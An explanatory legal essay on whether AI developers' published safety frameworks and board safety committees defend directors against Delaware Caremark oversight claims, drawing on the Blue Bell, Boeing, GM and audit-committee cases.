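# Safety frameworks and board safety committees as a defence to director oversight claims at AI companies

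## What an oversight claim against directors requires

An oversight claim is a lawsuit alleging that a company's directors or officers failed, in bad faith, to monitor the company. Lawyers also call it a Caremark claim, after the 1996 Delaware case that gave it its modern form. The law of the state where a company incorporates governs its directors' duties, and a great many American companies incorporate in Delaware. For decades these claims almost always failed at the outset, but that has changed somewhat. Shapira (2024), in *Conceptualizing Caremark*, describes a run of successful cases and reports that nearly every large corporate disaster now leads to an oversight suit.

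Oversight law matters to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Suppose one of them has published a safety framework and put a board committee in charge of safety. Then, in a serious accident, one of its models breaks into other firms' computer systems, regulators open investigations, and the company ends up paying several hundred million dollars. If stockholders sue the directors personally, do the framework and the committee defeat the suit?

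Safety frameworks and board safety committees probably defeat a charge that the board had no way of learning about danger. They are much less useful against a charge that the board learned of the danger and ignored it, and may even help stockholders prove it. No Delaware court appears to have ruled on an oversight claim over catastrophic AI risk, so both conclusions rest on cases about other industries.

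In a published safety framework, an AI developer states which capabilities it treats as dangerous, such as help with making biological weapons, and what safeguards it will apply to a model that has them. For an oversight claim, it matters more whether anyone must tell the board the results of tests for those capabilities.

A board safety committee is a group of directors the full board has formally assigned to oversee safety. Its value as a defence depends on facts such as how often it met, what papers it received and what it did after reading them.

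A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer assesses the dangers of its models and the state of its safeguards. When the report reaches the directors, it is also a record of what they knew and when.

### Why most suits end before any evidence comes in

Directors owe their duties to the corporation, so a claim for breach belongs to the corporation, and the board ordinarily decides whether to sue. Because a board can't be relied on to sue its own members, courts created the derivative suit, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Litigation*, a law-school text, reprints a 2004 Delaware opinion that calls the derivative suit an "ingenious device to police the activities of corporate fiduciaries". The suit seeks to recover the company's own losses, so people injured by an AI accident have no oversight claim unless they hold stock. They would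 have to sue the company under other law, such as negligence. The plaintiff must also have owned stock when the wrong occurred, so someone who buys shares after the news breaks in order to sue cannot do so.

Rule 23.1 of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, requires a stockholder suing on the company's behalf to state in the complaint what they did to get the board to act (a demand), or why asking would have been pointless (demand futility). The Delaware Supreme Court set the current test for futility in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), a suit over a share plan at Facebook. For each director and each claim, the court asks whether the director gained a material personal benefit from the alleged wrong, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who gained such a benefit or faces such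 liability. If the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half of the board, the stockholder may go ahead without a demand. The court applies the test to the board in office when the stockholder files suit, so demand is harder to excuse at a developer that has replaced most of its directors since the accident.

Outside directors seldom profit personally from a disaster, so oversight cases usually depend on how likely the directors are to be held liable. A second obstacle to showing that likelihood is exculpation. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute allows a company's charter to remove directors' liability in damages for careless conduct, including gross negligence, but not for bad faith. Companies routinely adopt these clauses, and the defendants in the original Caremark case relied on one.

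If the charter has an exculpation clause, directors who were merely careless cannot owe damages. They therefore face no substantial likelihood of liability, and the court treats them as able to decide impartially whether the company should sue. The court then dismisses the case because the stockholders should have asked the directors first. To avoid dismissal, stockholders must plead particular facts from which a judge could infer that at least half of the directors acted in bad faith, and they must do so before the court has allowed any general exchange of evidence. They can prepare by inspecting board minutes and similar papers through a books-and-records demand under section 220 of the same statute. However, in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, cited here as Boeing (2026), Zurn, a judge of the Court of Chancery, dismissed a complaint built on such papers, writing that the analysis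 "begins and ends with" demand futility.

### The two prongs

The 1996 case concerned Caremark, a health care company that earned much of its money from Medicare and Medicaid patients. Federal law forbade paying doctors to refer such patients. Caremark had been paying doctors for consulting and research, and some of those doctors sent it business. After indictments in 1994, the company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid governments and private parties about $250 million. Stockholders sued the directors to recover the losses, the two sides settled, and the court had to decide whether to approve the settlement.

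The Delaware Supreme Court had limited oversight claims in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), saying that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage" to catch wrongdoers. Allen (1996) read this narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. In his view, directors may assume that employees are honest, but they still need information to supervise the company. The federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 had also raised the penalties for corporate crime and rewarded companies that had programmes to detect it. Directors therefore have a duty to try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system they judge adequate. How detailed the system should be is a matter of business judgment.

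Allen still made liability very hard to establish. If directors did not know of the wrongdoing, only "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" would show a lack of good faith. His example was an utter failure even to attempt a reasonable system. He called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on.

The directors in that case were much like those of the imagined AI developer. The company had a written guide to contracts with doctors that lawyers usually reviewed each year. It also had an ethics manual, a hotline, an internal audit plan and a board committee for audit and ethics, and its outside auditor had found no material weakness in its controls. Experts had told the board that the payments were lawful, though contestable. None of this prevented the indictments. Allen nevertheless saw a "very low probability" that a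 court would find a breach, and he approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing and the company mainly promised further compliance measures, including a new board committee. He remarked that these changes were not very significant, since a working committee already existed. The comparison is limited, however, because Caremark's policies dealt with compliance with a federal statute, whereas much of what a safety framework covers may not be governed by any statute.

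The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard ten years later. Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, wrote for the court in a suit against fifteen present and former directors of AmSouth, a bank company that had come under government investigation, and the court upheld the dismissal. The opinion sets out two routes to liability, in words that Zurn and most other judges still quote:

- The directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". This is the first prong, or reporting-system prong.
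- The directors had such a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", and so kept themselves from learning of problems that needed their attention. This is the second prong, and a suit under it is a red-flag claim.

On either prong, according to the passage that Compliance Week reprinted, the stockholders must show that the directors knew they were not discharging their obligations. Allen had treated monitoring as part of the duty of care, but under *Stone* a director who consciously disregards a known duty to act breaches the duty of loyalty. Potter Anderson's *Recent Developments in Delaware Corporate Law* (2006) notes that the court refused to recognise a separate duty of good faith. The change matters for damages because exculpation clauses do not protect directors who breach the duty of loyalty.

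A safety committee that meets and receives reports is good evidence that an AI developer's board tried to set up an oversight system. But a red-flag claim presumes that a system exists, and the best proof that directors saw a warning is a report in their own committee's files. Shapira counts a further variant, the business-plan or Massey claim, named after a suit over a coal company that allegedly flouted mine-safety law. Stockholders bringing this claim allege that directors approved a plan to profit by breaking the law, so they need to identify an actual law that the developer chose to break.

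### Bad faith, gross negligence and a flawed effort

Bad faith means knowingly disregarding one's duties. Gross negligence is less culpable, but the difference is smaller than the terms suggest. Zurn explains that gross negligence in Delaware corporate law requires conduct akin to recklessness, and cites a statutory definition of recklessness as being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregarding it. A reckless director therefore ignores something they are aware of, as a bad-faith director does, but it is a risk rather than a duty.

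An AI company's board may know that a model carries a real chance of catastrophic misuse, hear the arguments and vote to release it. Outsiders might well call the vote reckless, but it is not in bad faith if the directors honestly believe that they are doing their job and serving the company, and do not know that the release would break the law.

A flawed effort at oversight is even further from liability. Suppose the accident came from a model whose safety tests the staff had skipped. If the committee asked for the results each quarter and managers wrongly told it that the tests were complete, the directors made an effort that failed. If the directors approved the framework without reading it and gave the tests no thought, a plaintiff could plausibly allege gross negligence, but an exculpation clause would defeat that claim. If they knew that nobody was bringing them test results, knew that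 they should be getting them, and did nothing, a court could infer bad faith.

An inattentive board can look identical from outside to one that decided to ignore its duties, because directors do not record such a decision in the minutes. Judges also presume that directors acted in good faith, and stockholders have to overcome that presumption with specific facts. Shapira explains that courts infer whether directors knowingly ignored their duties from how central the risk was to the company, how clear the warnings were and how closely they matched the later harm, and how plain the legal obligation was.

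The first of those signs concerns mission-critical risk, meaning a risk so central to the business that courts expect the board itself to monitor it. The idea took hold with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a Delaware Supreme Court ruling about food safety at an ice-cream maker. Directors can have sensible reasons for leaving minor hazards to managers, but Shapira argues that if they hand over the company's most critical risk and accept whatever they hear about it, they were probably not trying in good faith. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, a post from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, suggests that AI risk could qualify as mission-critical, while conceding that Delaware courts have given no clear yardstick. For a company whose whole business is AI models, showing that it qualifies looks like the easier part of the argument. The post also says that a court might first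 have to "envision an extreme hypothetical", but that phrase comes from a ruling on the hack of the software company SolarWinds. The judge there was discussing liability for failing to monitor business risk alone, with no breach of law, which is a separate and larger difficulty for AI plaintiffs. Even for mission-critical operations, stockholders still have to show bad faith.

Under the first prong, the court judges the directors' effort rather than whether the system worked. Zurn, drawing on earlier cases, says that directors who try to put in place and attend to a reasonable board-level reporting system have met their baseline duty. *Stone*, in a passage the law firm Gibson Dunn (2006) quoted to its clients, says that where there are no red flags, a court judges good faith by what the directors did to assure a reasonable system, not by "second-guessing" after employees have caused harm.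 Allen had already accepted that no sensibly designed system will catch everything.

In Allen's account, trying requires the board itself to judge, in good faith, that the reporting system's design will routinely bring it the right information in time. A safety framework is weak evidence of any effort by the board if the developer's staff wrote and published it, the directors never considered it, and nothing in it sends information to them.

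### Officers

Officers, the executives who run the company day to day, also owe oversight duties. The Court of Chancery held this in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023), a suit against David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources. Stockholders alleged that he had consciously ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had committed harassment himself. Laster thought it reasonable to infer that someone who committed harassment would knowingly overlook it in others, and the claim survived the motion to dismiss.

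An officer must make a good-faith effort to build an information system and must report red flags upward, generally only within his or her own area. A chief executive's area is the entire company. Other officers may also have to report a particularly egregious red flag in someone else's department. As with directors, liability requires bad faith. On this reasoning, the executives in charge of safety testing or security at an AI developer would owe oversight duties too, and they work much more closely with the test results than any director does.

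Stockholders who want to sue officers on the company's behalf still have to overcome the board's authority to decide whether the company sues. In Boeing (2026), the complaint also named thirteen officers, and Zurn dismissed the claim against them without examining their conduct. The directors faced no substantial likelihood of liability, so they could decide whether Boeing should sue its own executives.

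## How courts judge whether a reporting system is good enough

Judges decide first-prong claims largely from documents. On a motion to dismiss, the court reads the complaint alongside the committee charters, agendas, minutes, slide decks and emails that the company handed over before the suit, and gaps in those documents count against the directors. Boeing produced more than 44,100 documents before the first of its two oversight cases. The court in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021; "Boeing (2021)" here) thought it reasonable to infer that anything helpful to the directors and missing from those documents did not exist.

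At this stage judges also accept specific allegations as true, so the accounts of failed boards that follow are the stockholders' versions. These accounts come largely from company papers, and no court had tested them at trial.

### Boards with no system of their own

Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest ice-cream makers in the United States, recalled all its products in early 2015 after listeria, a dangerous food bacterium, spread through its plants and killed three people. The company stopped production at all its plants and laid off over a third of its workers. It ran so short of cash that it had to accept a private equity investment that diluted its existing stockholders, one of whom sued the directors.

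The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. In its view the stockholder was really complaining that Blue Bell's controls had worked badly, when an oversight claim has to show that there were none. Strine (2019), in *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, reversed that decision for the Delaware Supreme Court. He reasoned that a company with one product can thrive only if customers trust the product to be safe, so food safety was one of its central compliance issues. On the stockholder's account, the board had made no effort to monitor it. Zurn later set out the failings the court had relied on:

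- The board had no committee that dealt with food safety.
- No regular process or protocol required managers to keep the board informed about food safety practices, risks or reports.
- The board had no schedule for considering food safety risks, for example every quarter or twice a year.
- In a key period before the deaths, managers received reports containing red or at least yellow flags, and the board minutes gave no sign that they passed these on.
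- Managers gave the board some favourable information but withheld important reports that pointed the other way.
- Nothing in the record of board meetings suggested regular discussion of food safety.

The list includes both formal arrangements and evidence of what the directors actually learned. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), a law firm's note to clients, stressed that the facts were unusual and egregious, which would make the ruling narrow. But just over two years later, Zurn found the allegations against the board of Boeing, a much larger company, "remarkably similar".

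Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The model's larger engines tended to tilt its nose up, so Boeing had added software, known as MCAS, to push the nose back down. MCAS depended on a single external sensor that was prone to false readings, and in both crashes the software drove the plane downwards.

None of the five standing committees on Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety, and none of their charters mentioned it. The audit committee handled risk in general, but it never discussed the 737 MAX's safety from the plane's development until regulators grounded it. In December 2018, weeks after the first crash, the chief compliance officer gave the committee a risk update that did not list product safety as a compliance risk. Boeing's annual exercise to identify its main risks for the board concentrated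 on production and finance. A director who retired in 2011 had observed that the board had no tools for overseeing safety. The stockholders pointed out that several airlines, including Southwest, Delta and United, had made a board committee responsible for safety.

Employees also had no way to raise safety concerns with the directors. Boeing's main internal channel for those concerns was a Safety Review Board, which ranked below the most senior officers and did not report to the board of directors. In the summer of 2018, a longtime engineer and general manager at the 737 MAX plant wrote to the head of the 737 programme that, for the first time in his life, he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. Some such complaints reached senior management, but according to the stockholders, none reached the board.

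The timing and length of the board's discussions also counted against it. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, first wrote to the directors about the October crash a week after it. Their first call, on 23 November, was optional, and there are no minutes of it. At its regular meetings over two days in mid-December, the board set aside five minutes for eight "watch items", one of them about disruption to 737 MAX deliveries, and another five for a legal memo that covered the crash among other things. In February 2019 the directors resolved to delay any investigation of their own. They first examined MCAS critically at a meeting in late April, after the second crash and after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, had grounded the fleet.

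In September 2025, in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, a suit over the drug maker Teligent, the Court of Chancery considered another board accused of having no reporting system of its own.

### Why the managers' own safety work did not count

Blue Bell and Boeing both did a good deal of safety work below board level, and both answered to a regulator. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules required Blue Bell to control contamination in its plants, and the FAA had certified the 737 MAX after a long review. The directors' lawyers relied on this work in each case, but neither court accepted it as evidence of a board-level system.

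Zurn explained that directors of a large company cannot check its operations themselves, so they trust officers and employees to do their jobs. A reporting system makes that trust reasonable by bringing serious problems to the board's attention, so that the directors can take silence to mean that nothing is badly wrong. If nobody has to report such problems, the directors cannot draw that conclusion. Good safety work inside the company does not solve this, because the directors would hear nothing whether the work was going well or badly.

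Regulatory compliance was not enough, for a related reason. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal commentary website, the Supreme Court did not treat Blue Bell's nominal compliance with FDA monitoring requirements as showing that the board had a monitoring programme. Zurn quoted the court's explanation that routine regulatory requirements, although important, are not typically directed at the board. Boeing's directors argued that they had overseen the 737 MAX's safety by tracking the FAA's certification review. Zurn answered that they had tracked it to judge production timelines and revenue, and to strengthen the company's relations with the regulator.

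The FAA's approval also depended on information from Boeing, so a board that relied on certification was relying indirectly on its own managers. Boeing never updated its 2014 safety assessment after engineers changed MCAS to activate more readily, and its chief technical pilot urged the FAA to leave the software out of the agency's report on pilot training.

In the Boeing case, the court did not accept reports that managers chose whether to send as evidence of a board-level system for monitoring safety. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, wrote to the directors on his own initiative and chose what to include. After the Lion Air crash, he told them that the 737 MAX fleet was safe, that press reports of concealed information about MCAS were false, and that the crew and the airline's maintenance were to blame. The directors did not press him. Vice Chancellor Zurn wrote that for mission-critical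 safety, discretionary reports that mention safety as part of general operations do not support an inference that the board expected and received regular safety reports. She treated slides that named safety as an "enduring value" the same way.

Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019) drew the wider lesson from the ice-cream case that a board which delegates compliance completely to management may have failed to set up an oversight system. Neither opinion prevents directors from leaving the testing, the engineering and the first assessment of risk to staff, but directors need their own arrangement for hearing the results.

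A court applying this reasoning to an AI developer would probably treat a strong internal testing team much as Zurn treated Boeing's engineers. As with FAA certification, testing by a government institute or an independent laboratory before a model's release could show that the company took care, but it would not show that the directors were monitoring anything unless they received the results.

### Inferring that the directors knew

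The stockholders still had to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duties. In the ice-cream case, the Supreme Court inferred that knowledge from the failings taken together. Directors of a company that sells only ice cream almost certainly know that contaminated ice cream is dangerous, so ignorance is unlikely to explain why they made no arrangement at all to hear about contamination.

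Zurn held that the same inference was available against Boeing's directors, but she also found direct evidence in their own words. Five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins emailed lead director David Calhoun to propose spending almost an entire board meeting on quality. He recalled that at Medtronic, where both had been directors, every meeting had begun with product quality and safety, before financial results. Calhoun later told newspapers that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the plane. The complaint alleged that both claims were false, and Zurn took the falsehoods as evidence that Calhoun, at least, knew what the board should have been doing.

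Some of this evidence is weaker than the judge allowed. Collins proposed his remedy after both crashes, so he may only just have understood the problem. In the same email, he wrote that he did not believe Boeing had a systemic quality problem. The reference to Medtronic is stronger because it shows that two directors had already seen a board treat safety as its first item of business. The evidence was enough to survive a motion to dismiss, because at that stage the court draws reasonable inferences in the stockholders' favour. A trial might have gone differently, but the case settled.

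### Why a better system proves nothing

Delaware courts do not infer that directors acted in bad faith just because they lacked a reporting system that would have caught a problem. Someone can always describe such a system after an accident. The Court of Chancery applied this rule in 2015 in a stockholder suit over faulty ignition switches in General Motors cars. The stockholders complained that important information about the defect had not reached the directors. But GM had a system for reporting risk to its board. The court understood the complaint to be that GM should have had a better one, and dismissed the suit.

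*City of Detroit Police and Fire Retirement System v. Hamrock* (2022) took the same approach. The defendants were directors of NiSource, a utility whose Massachusetts gas network had a series of explosions in 2018. NiSource's board had a safety committee, and the Court of Chancery dismissed the claims. In Boeing (2026), Zurn quoted the Hamrock ruling for the point that updates about general risks may be "evidence that the reporting system is working as it should". On this view, a board that hears a lot about danger is more likely to have a working reporting system than one that hears nothing.

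Zurn also quoted an earlier ruling that stockholders can't show bad faith merely by showing that directors "failed to do all they should have done under the circumstances". Strine's opinion is consistent with this. The lower court had found that Blue Bell had some controls, but the Supreme Court asked whether the board itself had any and found none. GM's stockholders could not argue that their board had none, because information about risk did go to GM's directors.

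Suppose an AI developer's safety committee receives test results every quarter, and a model causes serious harm between two meetings. A stockholder might argue that monthly reports, stricter thresholds or an outside auditor would have revealed the danger. If a court reasoned as the Court of Chancery did about GM, it would find that the stockholder had only described a better system and dismiss the first-prong claim.

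The rule's limit depends on how a judge defines the risk. Boeing's lawyers argued in 2021 that the board had extensive reporting systems, and they could point to the audit committee, the annual risk exercise, ethics and compliance portals, internal audits, and regular legal and management updates. If the risk in question had been "compliance" or "risk" in general, the stockholders would only have been asking for a better system. Zurn asked specifically about aircraft safety, and none of these arrangements was dedicated to it.

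How broadly a court defines the mission-critical risk could also decide a case against an AI developer whose board regularly discussed privacy, copyright and harmful chatbot replies but never whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. That board has a reporting system, perhaps a poor one, if the risk is "AI safety", but arguably has none if the risk is catastrophic misuse. No Delaware court appears to have said how narrowly to define the risk. The Boeing precedent favours looking at the particular danger that makes the business hazardous, although Boeing's stockholders could point to a settled regulatory category, airworthiness.

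### Boeing before and after

The parties to the first Boeing case signed a settlement in November 2021, and the court approved it in March 2022. The company received $237.5 million and accepted a set of governance reforms. As Zurn describes them, these included:

- an independent Aerospace Safety Committee of the board;
- a Product and Services Safety Organization reporting to the chief engineer and to that committee;
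- substantial requirements for reporting to the board and the committee;
- a commitment that at least three directors would have knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or product safety oversight;
- separate people as chief executive and chair of the board.

Some of these measures predated 2021. According to the earlier opinion, Boeing's board set up the Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019 and the safety organisation a month later, before the first stockholder complaint that November. This did not protect the directors, because the claim concerned their conduct up to and between the crashes, and a committee created afterwards could not make up for their earlier lack of effort. Forming a committee did not guarantee directors' attention either. The board had formed another committee in April 2019 to examine aircraft policies, and more than half of its eighteen fact-finding sessions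 had only one director present.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off a 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair defective rivets and never put them back. They made no record of the removal and closed the panel without a quality inspection. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and, after an audit, alleged ninety-seven instances of noncompliance at Boeing and its supplier Spirit. Stockholders sued again, but the company's records were by then very different from those in the earlier suit.

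| | Record in Boeing (2021) | Record in Boeing (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None until April 2019 | Aerospace Safety Committee, at least 23 meetings from January 2022 to July 2024 |
| Safety at full board meetings | Not a regular topic until after the second crash | Discussed at every meeting |
| Management reports on safety | Occasional, at the chief executive's discretion | Regular reports to the board and its committees |
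| Telling directors about an accident | First email a week after the first crash | Target of 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable |
| First board-level meeting after the accident | Optional call 25 days later | Committee met within a day |
| Employees' safety concerns | No route to the board | Regular updates on an internal reporting programme |
| Directors' backgrounds | Many political insiders and finance executives, according to the stockholders | Committee of independent directors with engineering, aviation or safety expertise |

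At every board meeting, managers presented an update on the commercial aircraft division, including safety and quality risks, and twice a year the chief aerospace safety officer reported on safety initiatives. The safety committee received a register of known risks with measures and remedies, accounts of recent incidents and their causes, updates on the reporting programme for employees, and papers on subjects that needed special attention, such as the repair of earlier defects. The audit committee monitored compliance with FAA rules and with Boeing's 2021 agreement with prosecutors, and received a report each year on the main compliance risks. The 24-hour target for reporting significant safety incidents and regulatory actions ran from the moment Boeing learned of an event, and managers could report to either the board or the committee.

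These reports also informed the board's decisions. In October 2023, when the papers regularly covered defects in Spirit's parts, the board authorised a $100 million investment in the supplier. After the blowout, the safety committee met three times in a week, and some of its members planned to join a factory inspection on 18 January.

None of this prevented the accident. Federal investigators later concluded that the missing bolts were a symptom of "systemic nonconformance issues", and prosecutors decided that Boeing had breached its agreement with them. Zurn nevertheless described the board as attentive to safety and dismissed the claims, holding that its reports were not red flags that directors had ignored in bad faith.

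The two rulings concern the same company and come from the same judge, which makes them unusually easy to compare, but the underlying facts and claims differed. The 737 MAX crashes came from a flaw in software design and the blowout from poor manufacturing. In 2021 the stockholders argued both prongs, but in 2026 they did not plead a first-prong failure. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), by a firm that is not among the lawyers listed in the opinion, attributes this to the oversight structures Boeing had established under the settlement. The reforms probably helped the directors' defence most by removing the claim that had succeeded before.

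The stockholders did not plead a first-prong failure, so Zurn did not have to decide whether Boeing's system satisfied that prong. Debevoise calls her opinion one of the most detailed accounts a Delaware court has given of adequate oversight of a mission-critical risk. The opinion is detailed, but on the first prong it shows what stockholders with access to the company's papers chose not to challenge, which is not quite a holding that the system was adequate.

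One footnote suggests where such a system might still be open to challenge. The stockholders described several whistleblowers who said Boeing had retaliated against them. Zurn set these accounts aside because the stockholders had not alleged that the board knew of them, or that it had failed in bad faith to create a system that would have told it. In 2021 she had treated what managers knew but had not told the board as evidence that no system existed, but similar knowledge did not affect her 2026 decision because the stockholders had not made that argument.

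Zurn, a trial court judge, issued the ruling on 13 August 2026. Debevoise's note of 31 August mentions no appeal, but Delaware's thirty-day deadline for filing one had not yet passed.

### What a board must have, and what merely helps

Vice Chancellor Zurn warned in 2021 that the failings in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Blue Bell ice-cream case, are not a "prescriptive list". The Delaware Supreme Court requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, but gives them wide discretion to design one that suits their industry and resources.

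Taken together, the cases give that requirement some content, at least for a mission-critical risk:

- The directors themselves must make the effort, since compliance work by managers or regulators is no substitute.
- The system must cover the risk that matters, as Boeing's general risk processes did not.
- Information about the risk must reach the board as a matter of course. A board that hears only what the chief executive chooses to tell it has not set up a system.
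- Directors must pay attention to what arrives.

This reading comes from a handful of rulings on motions to dismiss, so a board that fell slightly short on one point would not automatically lose. Blue Bell and Boeing both operated under binding safety regulation, and Vice Chancellor Zurn relied on that regulation when she called aircraft safety mission-critical. If an AI developer is not under comparable regulation, stockholders suing its directors would have to address that difference.

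A dedicated safety committee is persuasive evidence of oversight, but courts do not require one. Strine faulted Blue Bell for having neither a committee nor a full-board process, which implies that either could have been enough. Zurn likewise examined whether Boeing's audit committee had taken on aircraft safety and concluded that nobody had. An AI company with a small board could presumably handle safety in full meetings if it did so regularly. A committee makes oversight easier to prove because it has its own charter, membership list and minutes. Its charter also settles the argument over whether "risk" was meant to include safety.

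A fixed review schedule comes closer to being necessary. Courts have not set a minimum frequency, and the Supreme Court offered quarterly or twice-yearly reviews only as examples. Boeing's committee met far more often, roughly nine times a year. But a board with no schedule depends on someone remembering to raise the subject, and the lack of one counted against the directors in both the ice-cream case and Boeing (2021).

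Expert and independent directors, a separate chair, a deadline for reporting incidents and a channel for employees' concerns also strengthened Boeing's record, but there is no sign that the law requires them. Several were terms of a settlement, and parties can agree to more than a court would order. For AI developers, the deadline may matter more than the other features, because a model can cause harm within hours of an incident. The employee channel also helps, because it gives the board a source of bad news that doesn't pass through the executives whose work is in question.

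Records matter to every part of the test, although no rule requires a particular kind. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) concluded from the Blue Bell ice-cream case that boards need to document their deliberations and responses so that directors can show they did their duty. They write from the defence side, as their firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, represented two Blue Bell executives in that case and Boeing's directors in both Boeing cases. The Boeing opinions support their conclusion. Boeing's board lost in 2021 partly because its papers lacked such a record, and won in 2026 with papers that recorded risks and the work under way to address them.

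Debevoise suggests recording each risk along with its diagnosis, the person responsible for it and the response. The firm adds that the 2025 amendments to section 220 make formal board materials especially important. A safety committee that did its substantive work in unminuted calls and private messages would have trouble proving that work later.

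## Committees and policies that exist only on paper

A company can appoint a committee, give it a charter and approve a written policy without any director learning more about the danger involved. If disaster follows, the directors will still cite all three in their defence, and judges will have to decide whether the system was nominal or merely weak. A nominal system, or paper structure, exists formally but neither informs the board about the risk nor affects its decisions. A weak system does some of this, but badly. Directors with a weak system probably tried and fell short, which is at worst gross negligence, whereas a nominal system may show that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

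### Audit committees that did little or nothing

The leading cases on oversight systems that exist only on paper concern audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its auditors. Laster (2013), in *In re China Agritech, Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, took his test from two earlier suits that stockholders had lost. In *Guttman v. Huang* (2003), a case about the chip maker Nvidia's accounts, the Court of Chancery described the allegations it would have wanted to see, such as an audit committee that "met only sporadically and devoted patently inadequate time to its work". Three years later, in a suit over the bank Citigroup, the court added the example of a formally constituted committee that failed to meet.

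China Agritech claimed to make fertiliser in China, and its founder controlled about 55 per cent of the stock. In 2008 the company admitted that it lacked the financial controls American rules required. It then recruited outside directors and put them on three new committees, including an audit committee whose charter required it to meet at least quarterly with managers and auditors. The company's filing implied that this committee never met in 2009. It acted three times by written consent, meaning that directors signed a resolution without meeting. When a stockholder asked for records, the company produced no audit committee minutes for 2009 or 2010.

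Several events in those two years called for the committee's attention. China Agritech bought a stake in a subsidiary from its founders for a price it publicly put at about $8 million, although an agreement in its files gave the price as $50,000. It raised $23 million for distribution centres that, according to the stockholder, it never built. It also replaced its auditor and made a committee member's daughter head of internal audit. The new auditor, Ernst & Young, reported delivery notes that appeared altered and a tax notice that appeared false, and the company dismissed the firm. Laster inferred that the audit committee "existed in name only". For 2009, the company had reported revenue of $76.13 million to American regulators and $6.99 million to Chinese ones, which supported his inference.

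Kandi Technologies, a Chinese company that sells parts for electric vehicles, is a harder case because its audit committee did meet. In March 2014, Kandi disclosed that its head of internal audit reported to the chief executive instead of to the committee, and that it lacked adequate controls over related-party transactions (deals with businesses tied to insiders or their families). It promised to fix both problems. *Hughes v. Hu* (Laster, 2020) describes what the committee did next.

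| Meeting | Length | Business |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May 2014 | 45 minutes | Related-party deals, with an approval procedure that the company later failed to produce |
| 30 May 2014 | 40 minutes | A new internal audit charter and a policy on related-party deals, which the company also failed to produce |
| 13 March 2015 | 50 minutes | Year-end results, and a policy drafted by managers that let them do business with a joint venture |
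| 7 March 2016 | 30 minutes | Year-end results, and managers' account of the year's related-party deals |
| 1 August 2016 | 1 hour | Quarterly results, a check of cash balances, related-party deals and government subsidies |

Two weeks after the meeting in March 2016, the committee signed a written consent covering more than $42 million of deals with a company in which Kandi's chief executive owned a stake. A year later Kandi announced that its accounts from 2014 onwards were unreliable.

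The directors replied that Kandi had an audit committee, a chief financial officer, internal auditors, a code of ethics and an outside accounting firm. They cited the General Motors ruling, in which the court dismissed a claim that the board should have had a better system. Laster answered that GM's directors had regularly reviewed the company's main risks and heard presentations on product safety, while Kandi's had been far less active. Kandi's audit committee met only when securities law required it, and it could not have carried out its charter in one short meeting a year. It also let managers write the policies and choose the auditor after those managers had shown they could not report related-party deals accurately. Delaware's statute lets directors rely in good faith on managers and experts, but Laster said oversight requires more than "blind deference" to them.

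The stockholder could therefore proceed. Kandi's directors and officers were still litigating the case four years later, as appellants in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Xiaoming Hu v. William Hughes, Jr* (2024).

In *Rich v. Chong* (2013), a Delaware Court of Chancery case, the jewellery company Fuqi International had an audit committee that tried to do its job. Fuqi had raised about $120 million from American investors. It then disclosed basic accounting errors, and later revealed that it had sent more than $130 million in cash to Chinese companies whose business it could not confirm. Fuqi said the recipients had repaid the money, but it never produced audited accounts to prove this. The audit committee hired lawyers and forensic accountants to investigate. According to two of its three members, managers then stopped paying the advisers, who withdrew or suspended their work. Both directors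 resigned in protest, but the complaint still named them as defendants.

A stockholder had also written to Fuqi's board demanding that it sue those responsible. The board formed a special committee of two directors to consider his demand, but according to the stockholder, the committee never did anything. It had no members left after one resigned and the other became chief executive. The court inferred that Fuqi's directors knew the company's controls were deficient and failed to act.

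A committee that exists only on paper can support either kind of oversight claim. Laster compared Kandi's directors to the ice-cream maker's board, which had made no effort to set up a system, but he also inferred that Kandi's directors had clear notice of irregularities and ignored them. The Fuqi ruling treated failing to use an audit committee as one way directors disable themselves from being informed, which is the language of the second prong. Stockholders can therefore argue that a committee existed in name only, even when they cannot identify a specific warning it ignored.

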